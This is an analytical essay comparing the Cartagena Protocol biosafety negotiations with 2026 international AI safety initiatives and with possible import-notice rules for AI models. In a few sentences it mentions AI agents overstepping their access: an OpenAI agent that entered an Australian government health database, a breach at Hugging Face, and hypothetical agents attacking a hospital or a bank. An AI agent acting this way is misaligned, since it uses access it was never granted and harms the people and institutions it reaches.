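The draft from Cartagena had a savings clause that preserved states' rights and duties under existing agreements, such as the WTO's, except where exercising those rights would seriously damage biodiversity. The Miami Group wanted to delete the exception. The EU and the Like-Minded Group believed the clause placed the Protocol below trade law even with the exception.

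The same draft contained a precaution clause that let governments refuse imports on incomplete evidence. Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, argued that the clause was unnecessary because the preamble and Article 1 already mentioned precaution. The other four groups all wanted the clause in the articles on import decisions, where a government could rely on it when refusing a shipment.

Each side got part of what it wanted. The Miami Group accepted precaution clauses for both seed and commodities. Negotiators moved the savings clause to the preamble, which guides interpretation of a treaty but does not normally create duties. According to the preamble, the Protocol does not change states' rights and obligations under existing agreements, but this is not intended to subordinate the Protocol to them. Falkner concludes that this wording left the underlying dispute unresolved.

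Pomerance considered the result far better than anything offered at Cartagena. For the Miami Group, he was largely right, judging by the EU's package of February 1999. That package left the treatment of grain to a later meeting, at which the United States would have had no vote, set stricter documentation requirements and did not promise to preserve trade rights. On precaution, however, the Miami Group would have done better to settle early, because the EU had offered to delete the clause that it later insisted on keeping.

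### Socio-economic considerations

Many developing countries also worried about economic harm. A GM crop might be safe to eat and still ruin farmers who grew a competing product. At Cartagena the Like-Minded Group wanted broad provisions on such effects, including an early warning system for commodities about to lose their market. The Miami Group wanted governments to consider social and economic consequences only when they resulted from damage to biodiversity, and only in decisions under the consent procedure.

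Article 26 lets a party consider socio-economic considerations when it decides on imports, if they arise from the effect of LMOs on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity. It emphasizes the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. Any decision must be consistent with the party's international obligations, which Tsioumani takes to mean mainly trade obligations.

If a GM maize displaces traditional varieties and a community loses both the seed and the knowledge of how to grow it, a government can consider that loss because it follows from a loss of biodiversity. If a GM oilseed only lowers the world price of palm oil, farmers abroad may lose just as much income, but the article does not obviously cover them.

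Falkner describes Article 26, on socio-economic considerations, as a concession that developing countries extracted. The article extends to decisions under a country's domestic measures for implementing the Protocol, which probably include decisions about grain. But the required link to biodiversity is close to what the Miami Group had proposed, so the exporters conceded less than the article's title suggests.

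### What the negotiators postponed

Liability was the largest omission. Developing countries wanted rules on who pays when an LMO causes damage, but the negotiators agreed only that the first meeting of the parties would start work on such rules, which they hoped to finish within four years. They also left that meeting to set procedures for dealing with parties that break the Protocol's rules. Industrial countries promised to cooperate on capacity-building but did not commit a specific sum. In Falkner's judgement, shelving liability, aid and detailed labelling made the agreement possible.

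Some exclusions were permanent. The Protocol does not apply to human medicines covered by other international agreements or organisations. LMOs in transit, or in contained use such as laboratory work, do not need advance consent, although states may regulate them. The Like-Minded Group had wanted fewer exemptions, but both the EU and the Miami Group opposed it on this.

### Export interests and domestic politics

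One explanation of these positions is that governments defended their exports. The Miami Group's membership fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since states joined because they already agreed. The group's choice of issues is better evidence. It accepted a requirement for importers' consent to shipments of GM seed but opposed one for grain, where its members had most of their money at stake. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay sided with rich exporters against most of the developing world. Argentina's delegate later thanked the Like-Minded Group for its readiness to understand her country's situation.

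The EU also protected its industries. Tsioumani groups it with the developing countries that wanted comprehensive coverage, but Falkner reports that it firmly opposed an all-inclusive protocol. Industrial countries were especially anxious to exclude pharmaceuticals because that sector had largely escaped the controversy over GM food and they did not want to draw it in.

Export interests explain other countries' positions less well. Brazil was a major soybean exporter, and Falkner lists it with India and China among the few developing countries with long-standing biotechnology strategies, yet none of the three joined the Miami Group. Japan may have had reason to want strict controls as the largest importer of LMOs, but it sat in the Compromise Group and joined Canada in proposing the WTO working group, perhaps because it bought so much foreign grain that it feared disruption. According to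 Third World Network, Singapore moved from the Like-Minded Group to the Compromise Group in Montreal.

The rival explanation is that governments' positions in the talks reflected their domestic politics and regulatory habits. In the EU, directives from 1990 required step-by-step environmental approval and gave member states a large say, while the United States had a faster procedure with less political involvement. Food scares had also damaged Europeans' trust in regulators. But long-standing habits cannot explain why the EU offered to drop the precaution clause in February 1999 and called it extremely important eleven months later. Falkner describes growing public hostility to GM food in Europe around this time, which fits the change better. The earlier offer may also have been a bargaining move to save the Cartagena talks, in which case the EU's real preference changed less than its proposals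 did.

In *The political economy of 'normative power' Europe* (2007), Falkner attributes the EU's support for precautionary biosafety rules mainly to shifts in the domestic political economy of agricultural biotechnology. He disputes that the EU, which he describes as a former laggard, led on biosafety because of its distinctive principles. The treaty also suited the EU because, as he had noted in 2000, it gave European rules more international legitimacy while adding little to them.

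Regulatory culture does not easily explain Canada's position. Canada had led the resistance to the precaution clause, yet its delegate told the Montreal conference that Canadian legislation already took a precautionary approach. Public opposition did not decide Canada's position either. During the talks, IATP (2000), a campaign group on farm trade, publicised a protest by fifteen organisations from the six Miami Group countries against their own governments. Fifteen organisations cannot speak for six populations, but their protest suggests that a national position often reflects which domestic groups prevailed. In Canada, exporters' concerns outweighed both the protests and the country's regulatory practice. European governments had much less grain trade to lose by listening to the public.

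If interests matter this much, coalitions should change as the technology spreads. Pomerance predicted that developing countries would start to export GM products and would then dislike the duties that the Like-Minded Group wanted to place on exporters. In *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity*, Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025) found that the decisions the Convention's parties took in 2022 and 2024 moved towards weaker and vaguer rules on biotechnology. They attribute this mainly to changing coalitions, underpinned by changes in the global political economy of biotechnology. This broadly fits Pomerance's prediction, although they studied newer questions such as synthetic biology rather than the grain trade.

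## Where states stand on AI safety agreements in 2026

Governments are not yet negotiating a single AI treaty, so they can take part in several initiatives at once, whereas a state in the Cartagena talks belonged to one negotiating group at a time. During 2026, governments founded an organisation in Shanghai, issued two joint calls on frontier AI and planned a warning channel between Washington and Beijing, while the United Nations pursued a separate process. Incidents involving AI agents, including the Hugging Face breach, made much of this work urgent. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

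### The Nordic call

Finland and Norway published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. It makes demands of three groups. Companies should test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

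The third demand is the most ambitious, although the word "explore" creates little obligation. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds. Under the Nordic proposal, a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to meet, including those with no frontier AI company of their own.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, not counting Türkiye. The others include Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and two Gulf states. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission,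 according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Nordic call as groundwork but is friendlier to industry. Its stated aim is "safe adoption", and it asks for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools.

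*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, along with six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

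The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The criticism has merit because the companies agreed to no shared limit on risk, so each can still decide that its own model is safe enough. More governments have backed the declaration since then. Global Issues reported 17 states by 20 November, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government. He also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. Such a rule would give the declaration some of the force that trade restrictions gave the Montreal Protocol, but no government is bound to adopt one.

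### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. The Asian signatories include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the African signatories include Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

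This is the only one of the year's initiatives that created an intergovernmental organisation. Its founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and say they will promote cooperation and global governance. These aims are very broad and do not include the Nordic demand for testing before release. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South" and promised training places for developing countries.

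The organisation is outside the UN system, although Chinese diplomats insist that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not treat the organisation as a rival, at least in public. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. He also told the audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology, a point that applies to China as much as to the United States.

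### The Security Council debate

As president of the UN Security Council in September, France called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, held on the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, but had never focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security because it gives more people access to expertise that they could misuse in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. On the same day Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

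Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he said more bluntly that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His 2026 wording leaves room for talks, provided they do not produce an authority over American companies. President Donald Trump sounded less flexible. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

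China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered by calling for more governance. 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a reprint of an account by the state news agency Xinhua, summarises his speech in Chinese. Fu asked states to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel, developing countries to have a stronger voice, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support.

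Much of the speech was about markets. Fu said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and warned that these groups would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. In another Council debate on 24 November, he also urged governments not to stretch the concept of national security or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). These complaints fit China's position as a producer whose rivals restrict its trade in technology.

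Neither account of Fu's speeches mentions mandatory testing before release or thresholds that would trigger a meeting of states. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) fairly describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, but that position is far from agreeing to let foreign evaluators examine Chinese models.

### The US–China incident channel

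By then the United States and China had already agreed, at a summit in Beijing in May, to hold a new round of AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who argued that such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such knowledge can calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be.

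China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical. The American version uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just systems that exceed human abilities, because Trump dislikes the term AI.

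Analysts compared the channel to a nuclear hotline, but the governments have published little about how it would work. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. A week later, the next talks were still due, and the governments had not said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

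The channel's usefulness could depend on the missing threshold for warnings. Each government has reasons to hide an incident that reveals a weakness or a secret capability, and a vague duty to warn makes hiding it easier. Other states have no part in the channel. If an AI agent built in California damaged a hospital network in Kenya, the announcement would not oblige the US government to tell the Kenyan government.

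### The UN process and the Bridgetown summit

All 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, promising more cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly established two bodies (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss safety, the needs of developing countries, economic effects and how to make national rules compatible. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States opposed the effort at its launch.

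The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. He presumably meant substantive discussions, since all of them had adopted the Compact two years earlier. Even so, the figure shows how few governments had been active in AI discussions.

On 23 November Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and left military uses off the agenda. They did not plan to negotiate a text. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the proposal as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation.

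The summit ended with a call for UN members to start discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot do these things alone. Much of this overlaps with the Nordic call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

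### Who signed what

The table lists the first signatories of the two calls and the states that press reports name as founders of the Shanghai organisation. A dash does not necessarily mean that a state refused to join, because at least 12 more states joined the Nordic call and at least 11 more joined the Paris Call after they launched, and the reports name only 13 of the 29 Shanghai founders.

| States | Nordic call | Paris Call | Shanghai organisation | US–China channel |
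|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| France | – | Signed | – | – |
| Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Signed | – | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | Signed | – | Founder | – |
| Belarus, Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela | – | – | Founder | – |
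| China | – | – | Founder | Party |
| United States | – | – | – | Party |
| India | – | – | – | – |

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a state supporting both camps. In July President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said the Shanghai organisation could become a leading international institution for AI. In September he signed the Nordic call, which asks UN members to explore a different institution. The two positions are compatible in principle, since one body would promote cooperation and the other would set standards and enable verification. He may also have wanted influence in whichever body became more important.

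### Regions without a common position

**India and Brazil** both stayed out of the Miami Group but have diverged on AI. Brazil helped found the Shanghai organisation. India appears in none of the columns above, so its position is unclear. It may be waiting for better terms, distrust an organisation led by China, or have joined one of the calls later. Brazil's signature is better evidence of where it wants to discuss AI than of how much risk it would accept.

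**African governments** have not acted as a bloc. Ten helped found the Shanghai organisation, while only Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Nordic call. Ethiopia, which often spoke for developing countries in the biosafety talks, chose the Shanghai organisation. Those talks gave African states a reason to stay united, because they were all bargaining over one text. In 2026 each government could respond separately to whatever it was offered.

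**Gulf states** are divided too. Bahrain signed both calls, and the United Arab Emirates signed the Nordic one. Both countries' foreign ministers signed the Nordic call, endorsing mandatory testing before release, a stronger demand than a general appeal for responsible AI. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not among the first signatories of either call.

**Small island states'** most prominent advocate was Mottley, who complained that they often have no say in rules that affect them. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes: "It has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. These demands concern the terms on which a country imports AI and would not restrict what the producer builds. A small buyer acting alone has little power to impose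 such terms, which gives Barbados a reason to prefer the UN.

The need is greater in poorer countries. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown meeting that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Many developing states would agree with both points, so a call that offered only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

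### How far stakes explain the pattern

Canada and Australia, both former members of the Miami Group, provide a rough test of whether a country's stakes shape its position. In the 1990s they exported grain and joined the United States in resisting strict biosafety rules. They now buy most of their frontier AI from abroad, and both signed the Nordic call at its launch. This shift is hard to explain by a national habit of caution or of free trade. However, two countries are a small sample, and the comparison is inexact because the Miami Group was negotiating a binding treaty, while the Nordic call is not binding.

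The rest of the Nordic list also fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory fairly well. Few of the first signatories host a leading developer, so the cost of mandatory testing would fall mostly on foreign companies. These countries are also exposed to harm from models they did not build, so they count as pushers. Australia's incident is an example of this exposure, but Albanese disclosed it after he had signed, so how much it influenced him is uncertain.

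Stakes also help explain why the United States has no equivalent of the Miami Group in AI negotiations. Argentina, Canada and the group's other members had GM grain to sell, but very few countries sell frontier AI, and the other large producer is China, America's main rival. Most US allies are customers who want the product but also want someone to check it. Stakes also help explain the US–China channel, which could reduce a danger to both producers without giving anyone else authority over their companies.

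The change in the American position since 2024 is harder to explain this way. The United States was already the leading producer when it joined the Seoul declaration in 2024, and its companies' safety problems have since become more visible. Its material stake is a reason to stay out of agreements and the evidence of danger is a reason to join them, but neither clearly explains the switch. A new administration has taken office since the declaration, which suggests a change in risk tolerance or in who had influence in Washington. However, the Nordic call also asks for more than the Seoul declaration did, including an institution that could enable verification.

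China is an AI producer that speaks in favour of global governance, which can fit the theory because producers have different stakes. A country that is behind may gain from rules that constrain the leader, and a framework in which every state has a voice suits a government that expects support from developing countries. Fu's defence of each country's right to choose its suppliers resembles the Miami Group's case for open markets. Willingness to accept inspections would distinguish a real preference for safety from a preference for forums where China has support, but none of this shows whether China would accept them.

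Some differences between importers remain unexplained. Brazil and Indonesia joined the Shanghai organisation, while Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic call, although all four mainly use AI that others build. Their relations with China or the benefits each expected could explain the difference, and some of the four may have joined both. Britain, Japan and South Korea are wealthy and technically capable, yet none was among the first to sign either call. They may have joined within weeks, but if they stayed out, they are three sizeable exceptions to a theory based on importers' interests.

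Companies do not divide neatly by national interest either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not. Google did not sign, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had backed a proposal to slow frontier development until safety work and oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported it. A company might sign because it fears an accident, wants one predictable set of rules, or expects a declaration without common limits to be little burden, and its motive cannot be inferred from the signature alone.

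## Consent before import, and its counterpart for AI models

None of the AI initiatives of 2026 gives importing states anything like advance informed agreement, the Cartagena Protocol's procedure for GM seed. The Nordic call, published by Finland's president, does not mention importers' consent. Some national AI laws fill part of this gap.

### One shipment of GM seed

Suppose a South African company wants to sell a new GM maize seed in Mozambique. Both countries are parties to the Protocol, so advance informed agreement applies. Article 8 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, in the text that the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity published in 2000, requires South Africa to notify Mozambique in writing or make the company do so. The notice goes to Mozambique's competent national authority, the office the country has named to handle such requests.

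The notice must describe the inserted DNA and the traits it produces, the intended use, the quantity and safe handling methods. It must also include an existing risk assessment, and state whether South Africa has approved or banned the seed and how other governments responded to similar notices. South African law must require the company's information to be accurate. Gupta argues in *Governing Biosafety in India* that the Protocol shifts the burden of sharing information to the producers of GM organisms. That helps Mozambique most if it could not have obtained the data itself.

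If the notice arrives on 1 March, Mozambique has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it (Article 9). In its reply, Mozambique gives the date of receipt and says whether the notice looks complete and whether it will follow its own rules or the Protocol's decision procedure. Its own rules must be consistent with the Protocol.

Mozambique must then ensure that someone assesses the risk (Article 15). It can require the company to do the work or pay for it, which matters because 66 parties had never assessed an LMO, according to an older survey reported by IISD, a research institute. Under Annex III, the assessor identifies new characteristics that could cause harm, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, combines these into an overall risk, and advises whether that risk is acceptable or manageable. The assessor compares the modified plant with its unmodified parent, for the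 place where farmers will grow the seed. An assessment from South Africa might therefore be incomplete if different insects feed on maize in Mozambique.

Mozambique's decision is due on 26 November, 270 days after the notice arrived (Article 10). It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information or extend the deadline by a defined period. Days spent waiting for information don't count toward the 270, so if the company takes 60 days to answer a question, the deadline moves to 25 January. Mozambique must give reasons unless it approves without conditions, and it may refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain.

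Under Article 12, Mozambique may change its decision, including an approval, at any time in light of new scientific information. It then has 30 days to inform anyone who has notified it of shipments of that seed. The company or the South African government can request a review if circumstances or the evidence change, and Mozambique must answer within 90 days. Later shipments of the same seed need not repeat the full procedure, but Mozambique may require another risk assessment.

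### Why silence is not consent

If Mozambique misses either deadline, the company is still not allowed to ship the seed. If silence counted as consent, exporters would benefit from sending notices to the most understaffed ministries. Some governments might not receive the notice at all. In June 2026, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* listed 13 parties, including Algeria, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, that had not supplied information on a competent authority.

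The rule is hard on exporters because a government can leave an application unanswered indefinitely, for instance to avoid explaining a refusal. But an importing state can relax the rule by telling the exporter that the shipment may go ahead after at least 90 days without further written consent. Under Article 13, it can also exempt certain LMOs in advance or let a shipment arrive at the same time as the notice.

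### How often states use the procedure

Gupta's *Advance Informed Agreement* calls the procedure the Protocol's central governance mechanism, but few states have much experience with it. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), only 19 parties, 21% of those compared, reported receiving a notification about LMOs for release into the environment. Fifteen had made a decision. Seven reported a conditional approval, two an unconditional approval and two a prohibition.

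The share that had received a notification was 13 percentage points lower than in an earlier round of reports. The decline may not be real, because the earlier question had no time limit and the later one covered only the reporting period. Companies may introduce few new seeds across borders, or may not apply where they expect a refusal, so low use does not prove that the procedure has failed. But it leaves little experience to show how the procedure would cope with many applications at once.

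Some parties also lack the domestic law that the procedure relies on. In the same review, a quarter of parties did not legally require their exporters to notify the importing state. In the latest round of national reports, tallied in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, 64 countries (43%) said their measures to implement the Protocol were fully in place.

### Grain and the words "may contain"

Most trade in LMOs avoids the consent procedure, which exempts commodities for food, feed or processing. Garton, Falkner and Tarasofsky (2006), in *Documentation Requirements Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, report that these commodities make up the "vast majority" of LMOs traded each year. Exporters in countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States, also have no duty under Article 8.

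For commodities, an Article 11 notice in the Biosafety Clearing-House replaces individual notice to the importing state. The approving government must post it within 15 days of approval, with a description of the modification and a risk assessment. An importing state must then find the entry and act under its own law. Pythoud, in *Commodities*, traces this arrangement to the 1999 Vienna meeting, where negotiators came to believe that the importer should apply any measures on commodities. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide before the first import, based on a risk assessment and within 270 days. Missing that deadline implies neither consent nor refusal.

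The Clearing-House also holds national laws, summaries of risk assessments and final import decisions, so a small regulator can learn from a larger one. The system works only if governments post their information. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2026 committee report lists seven parties that claimed to have some biosafety measures but had published either none of them or only a preliminary framework in the Clearing-House.

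The dispute over labelling grain continued after the Protocol came into force. Article 18 gave the parties until September 2005 to settle the details of the "may contain" label, including whether documents should name the LMOs in a shipment. Brazil and New Zealand repeatedly blocked agreement at a meeting in Montreal that year. Brazil had once belonged to the Like-Minded Group, and Garton and colleagues link its change of side to its growing GM exports.

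In 2006 Brazil hosted the next meeting and proposed a compromise. Exporters would write "contains" on the documents if they had kept the grain separate and knew which LMOs it held, and "may contain" if not. In both cases they would list the LMOs by name and code. Mexico, with support from Paraguay and Peru, obtained a clause that exempted trade with non-parties, and therefore cargoes from the United States. The parties rejected a firmer promise to drop "may contain", but agreed to consider doing so in 2012. They made even less progress on a separate document for LMO cargoes, and in 2014 a decision published by the Convention on Biological Diversity ended the regular review of whether one was needed.

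The compromise left exporters with a reason not to find out what they were shipping. *Intervention on Article 18*, a statement on the 2006 decision, criticised it for letting them list every GM variety of a crop grown in their country. Suppose a document lists ten varieties of maize and the importing state has approved only four of them. Officials cannot tell from the document whether the cargo is legal, and have to test it, turn it away or approve the other six. Gupta (2010) concludes in *Transparency as Contested Political Terrain* that the disclosure rules followed the market instead of shaping it. Importers need sampling and testing equipment to make use of what exporters disclose, so in practice the burden of checking the cargo falls on them.

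### What states can demand before an AI model arrives

Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which can be before release. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU needs a representative there.

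The developer does not need the Commission's approval, however, and can put the model on sale if the Commission does not respond, which is the reverse of the Protocol's rule on silence. The Commission's main powers apply once the model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

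China's system is closer to consent. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register a model before launching it. The rules also cover services from abroad, and the regulator can have violating services blocked. Much of the review concerns content, including political content, so registration is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with a cyberattack. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

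Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is an example from a developing state. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a high- or medium-risk system into use. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, and foreign providers of these systems need a contact point in Vietnam. The ministry therefore receives a notice similar to the one in Article 8, but no treaty requires the developer's home government to ensure that the information is accurate. To challenge a company's classification, the ministry would need its own testers and access to the system.

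Two Italian cases suggest that these laws give a state more control over an online service than over a model people can download. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the underlying model. Both cases concerned privacy. A small state might obtain fewer concessions than Italy, which is part of a large, rich market.

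### Designing a notice for AI models

A model can reach a country as an online service that runs on the developer's computers, or as downloadable weights, the numbers adjusted in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Either can change after it arrives. A workable notice for an online service would differ from one for downloadable weights.

| What arrives | What the notice would contain | Sender and recipient | Where it breaks |
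|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Test results, safeguards, supported languages | Developer to the importing state's regulator | A ban stops lawful local use, but not attacks launched from abroad |
| Downloadable weights | Tests with the safeguards removed, planned release date | Developer and its home government to all states | One upload reaches every country, and nobody can recall the copies |
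| Update or new capability | What changed, and which tests the developer repeated | Developer to every regulator it notified earlier | Frequent changes, with no settled measure of which ones matter |

The Protocol's procedure could work for an online service with few changes. The developer would notify the regulator, which would assess the model or accept someone else's assessment, and the developer would keep the service closed to local customers until the regulator answered. But the 270-day period would be too long. A developer that released a new model every four months would have two successors out before the regulator had to decide on the first.

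Consent is much harder to arrange for downloadable weights. If each of 170 states had to agree before a developer uploaded a model, one refusal would block the release everywhere. If 169 approvals were enough, people in the remaining state could still download the model. Users can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered model under a new name, leaving no obvious company to send a second notice. Farmers can save and replant GM seed too, but each generation needs land and a growing season.

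Importing states would therefore depend on the government of the developer's country, which can act before the upload. That government could require testing and warn every other state a fixed number of weeks before release. The importing states would have no veto, but their banks and hospitals would have time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. The developer could share the test results without the weights. Article 21 of the Protocol offers a precedent, because it protects commercial secrets but does not let a company keep the emergency plans or the summary of the risk assessment confidential.

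Model updates need something like Article 13's simplified procedure, with notice given at the same time as a minor change and before a major one. But a model can also become more dangerous when users connect it to new tools, and a rule triggered by import would miss this because no new version crosses a border. Developers would also have to report newly discovered capabilities, and importing states would need a right to reconsider their decisions, like the one in Article 12.

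If ten developers each released three models a year and notified 170 states individually, they would send 5,100 notices, while a clearing-house would need only 30 entries. Someone in each government would still have to read those entries, and the Protocol's record on this is discouraging. The Convention on Biological Diversity's committee report lists 25 parties, among them Brazil and Barbados, that had not supplied a contact point for warnings about accidental releases of LMOs.

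The grain dispute also suggests that notices need careful wording. A developer that declared its model "may be able to" assist with every dangerous task on a list would disclose a lot without helping a regulator decide anything. A useful rule would require the developer to run specified tests and report the scores, so that it could not protect itself by choosing not to find out what its model can do.

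### Shared tests and separate decisions

The usual argument against national consent is that it would fragment the market. Developers would face different tests, deadlines and forms in every country, and might delay their products or skip markets too small to justify the effort. A large buyer such as the EU could insist on its own tests, but a small country such as Barbados probably could not.

The grain trade gives this argument some support. By 2006, according to Garton and colleagues, the threshold above which a shipment counted as GM ranged from 0.9% GM material in the EU to 5% in Mexico, Canada and the United States. A shipment with 3% would therefore count as GM in the EU but not in Canada. *Documentation Requirements for Living Modified Organisms*, an arrangement for commodity shipments, uses the 5% limit for non-LMO contracts, but only if the importing country's rules allow it. The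 arrangement therefore makes trade easier between countries with similar rules but doesn't remove the difference from Europe.

Governments can reduce the cost by sharing test results while making their own decisions. Under an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) system dating from 1981, participating governments accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories used agreed methods, but each government decides whether to allow the chemical. The Protocol also permits regional agreements on LMOs, provided they do not lower the level of protection (Article 14). For AI, the common standards and trusted evaluation in every region proposed in the Nordic call would be a start, although the call does not ask governments to recognise one another's results.

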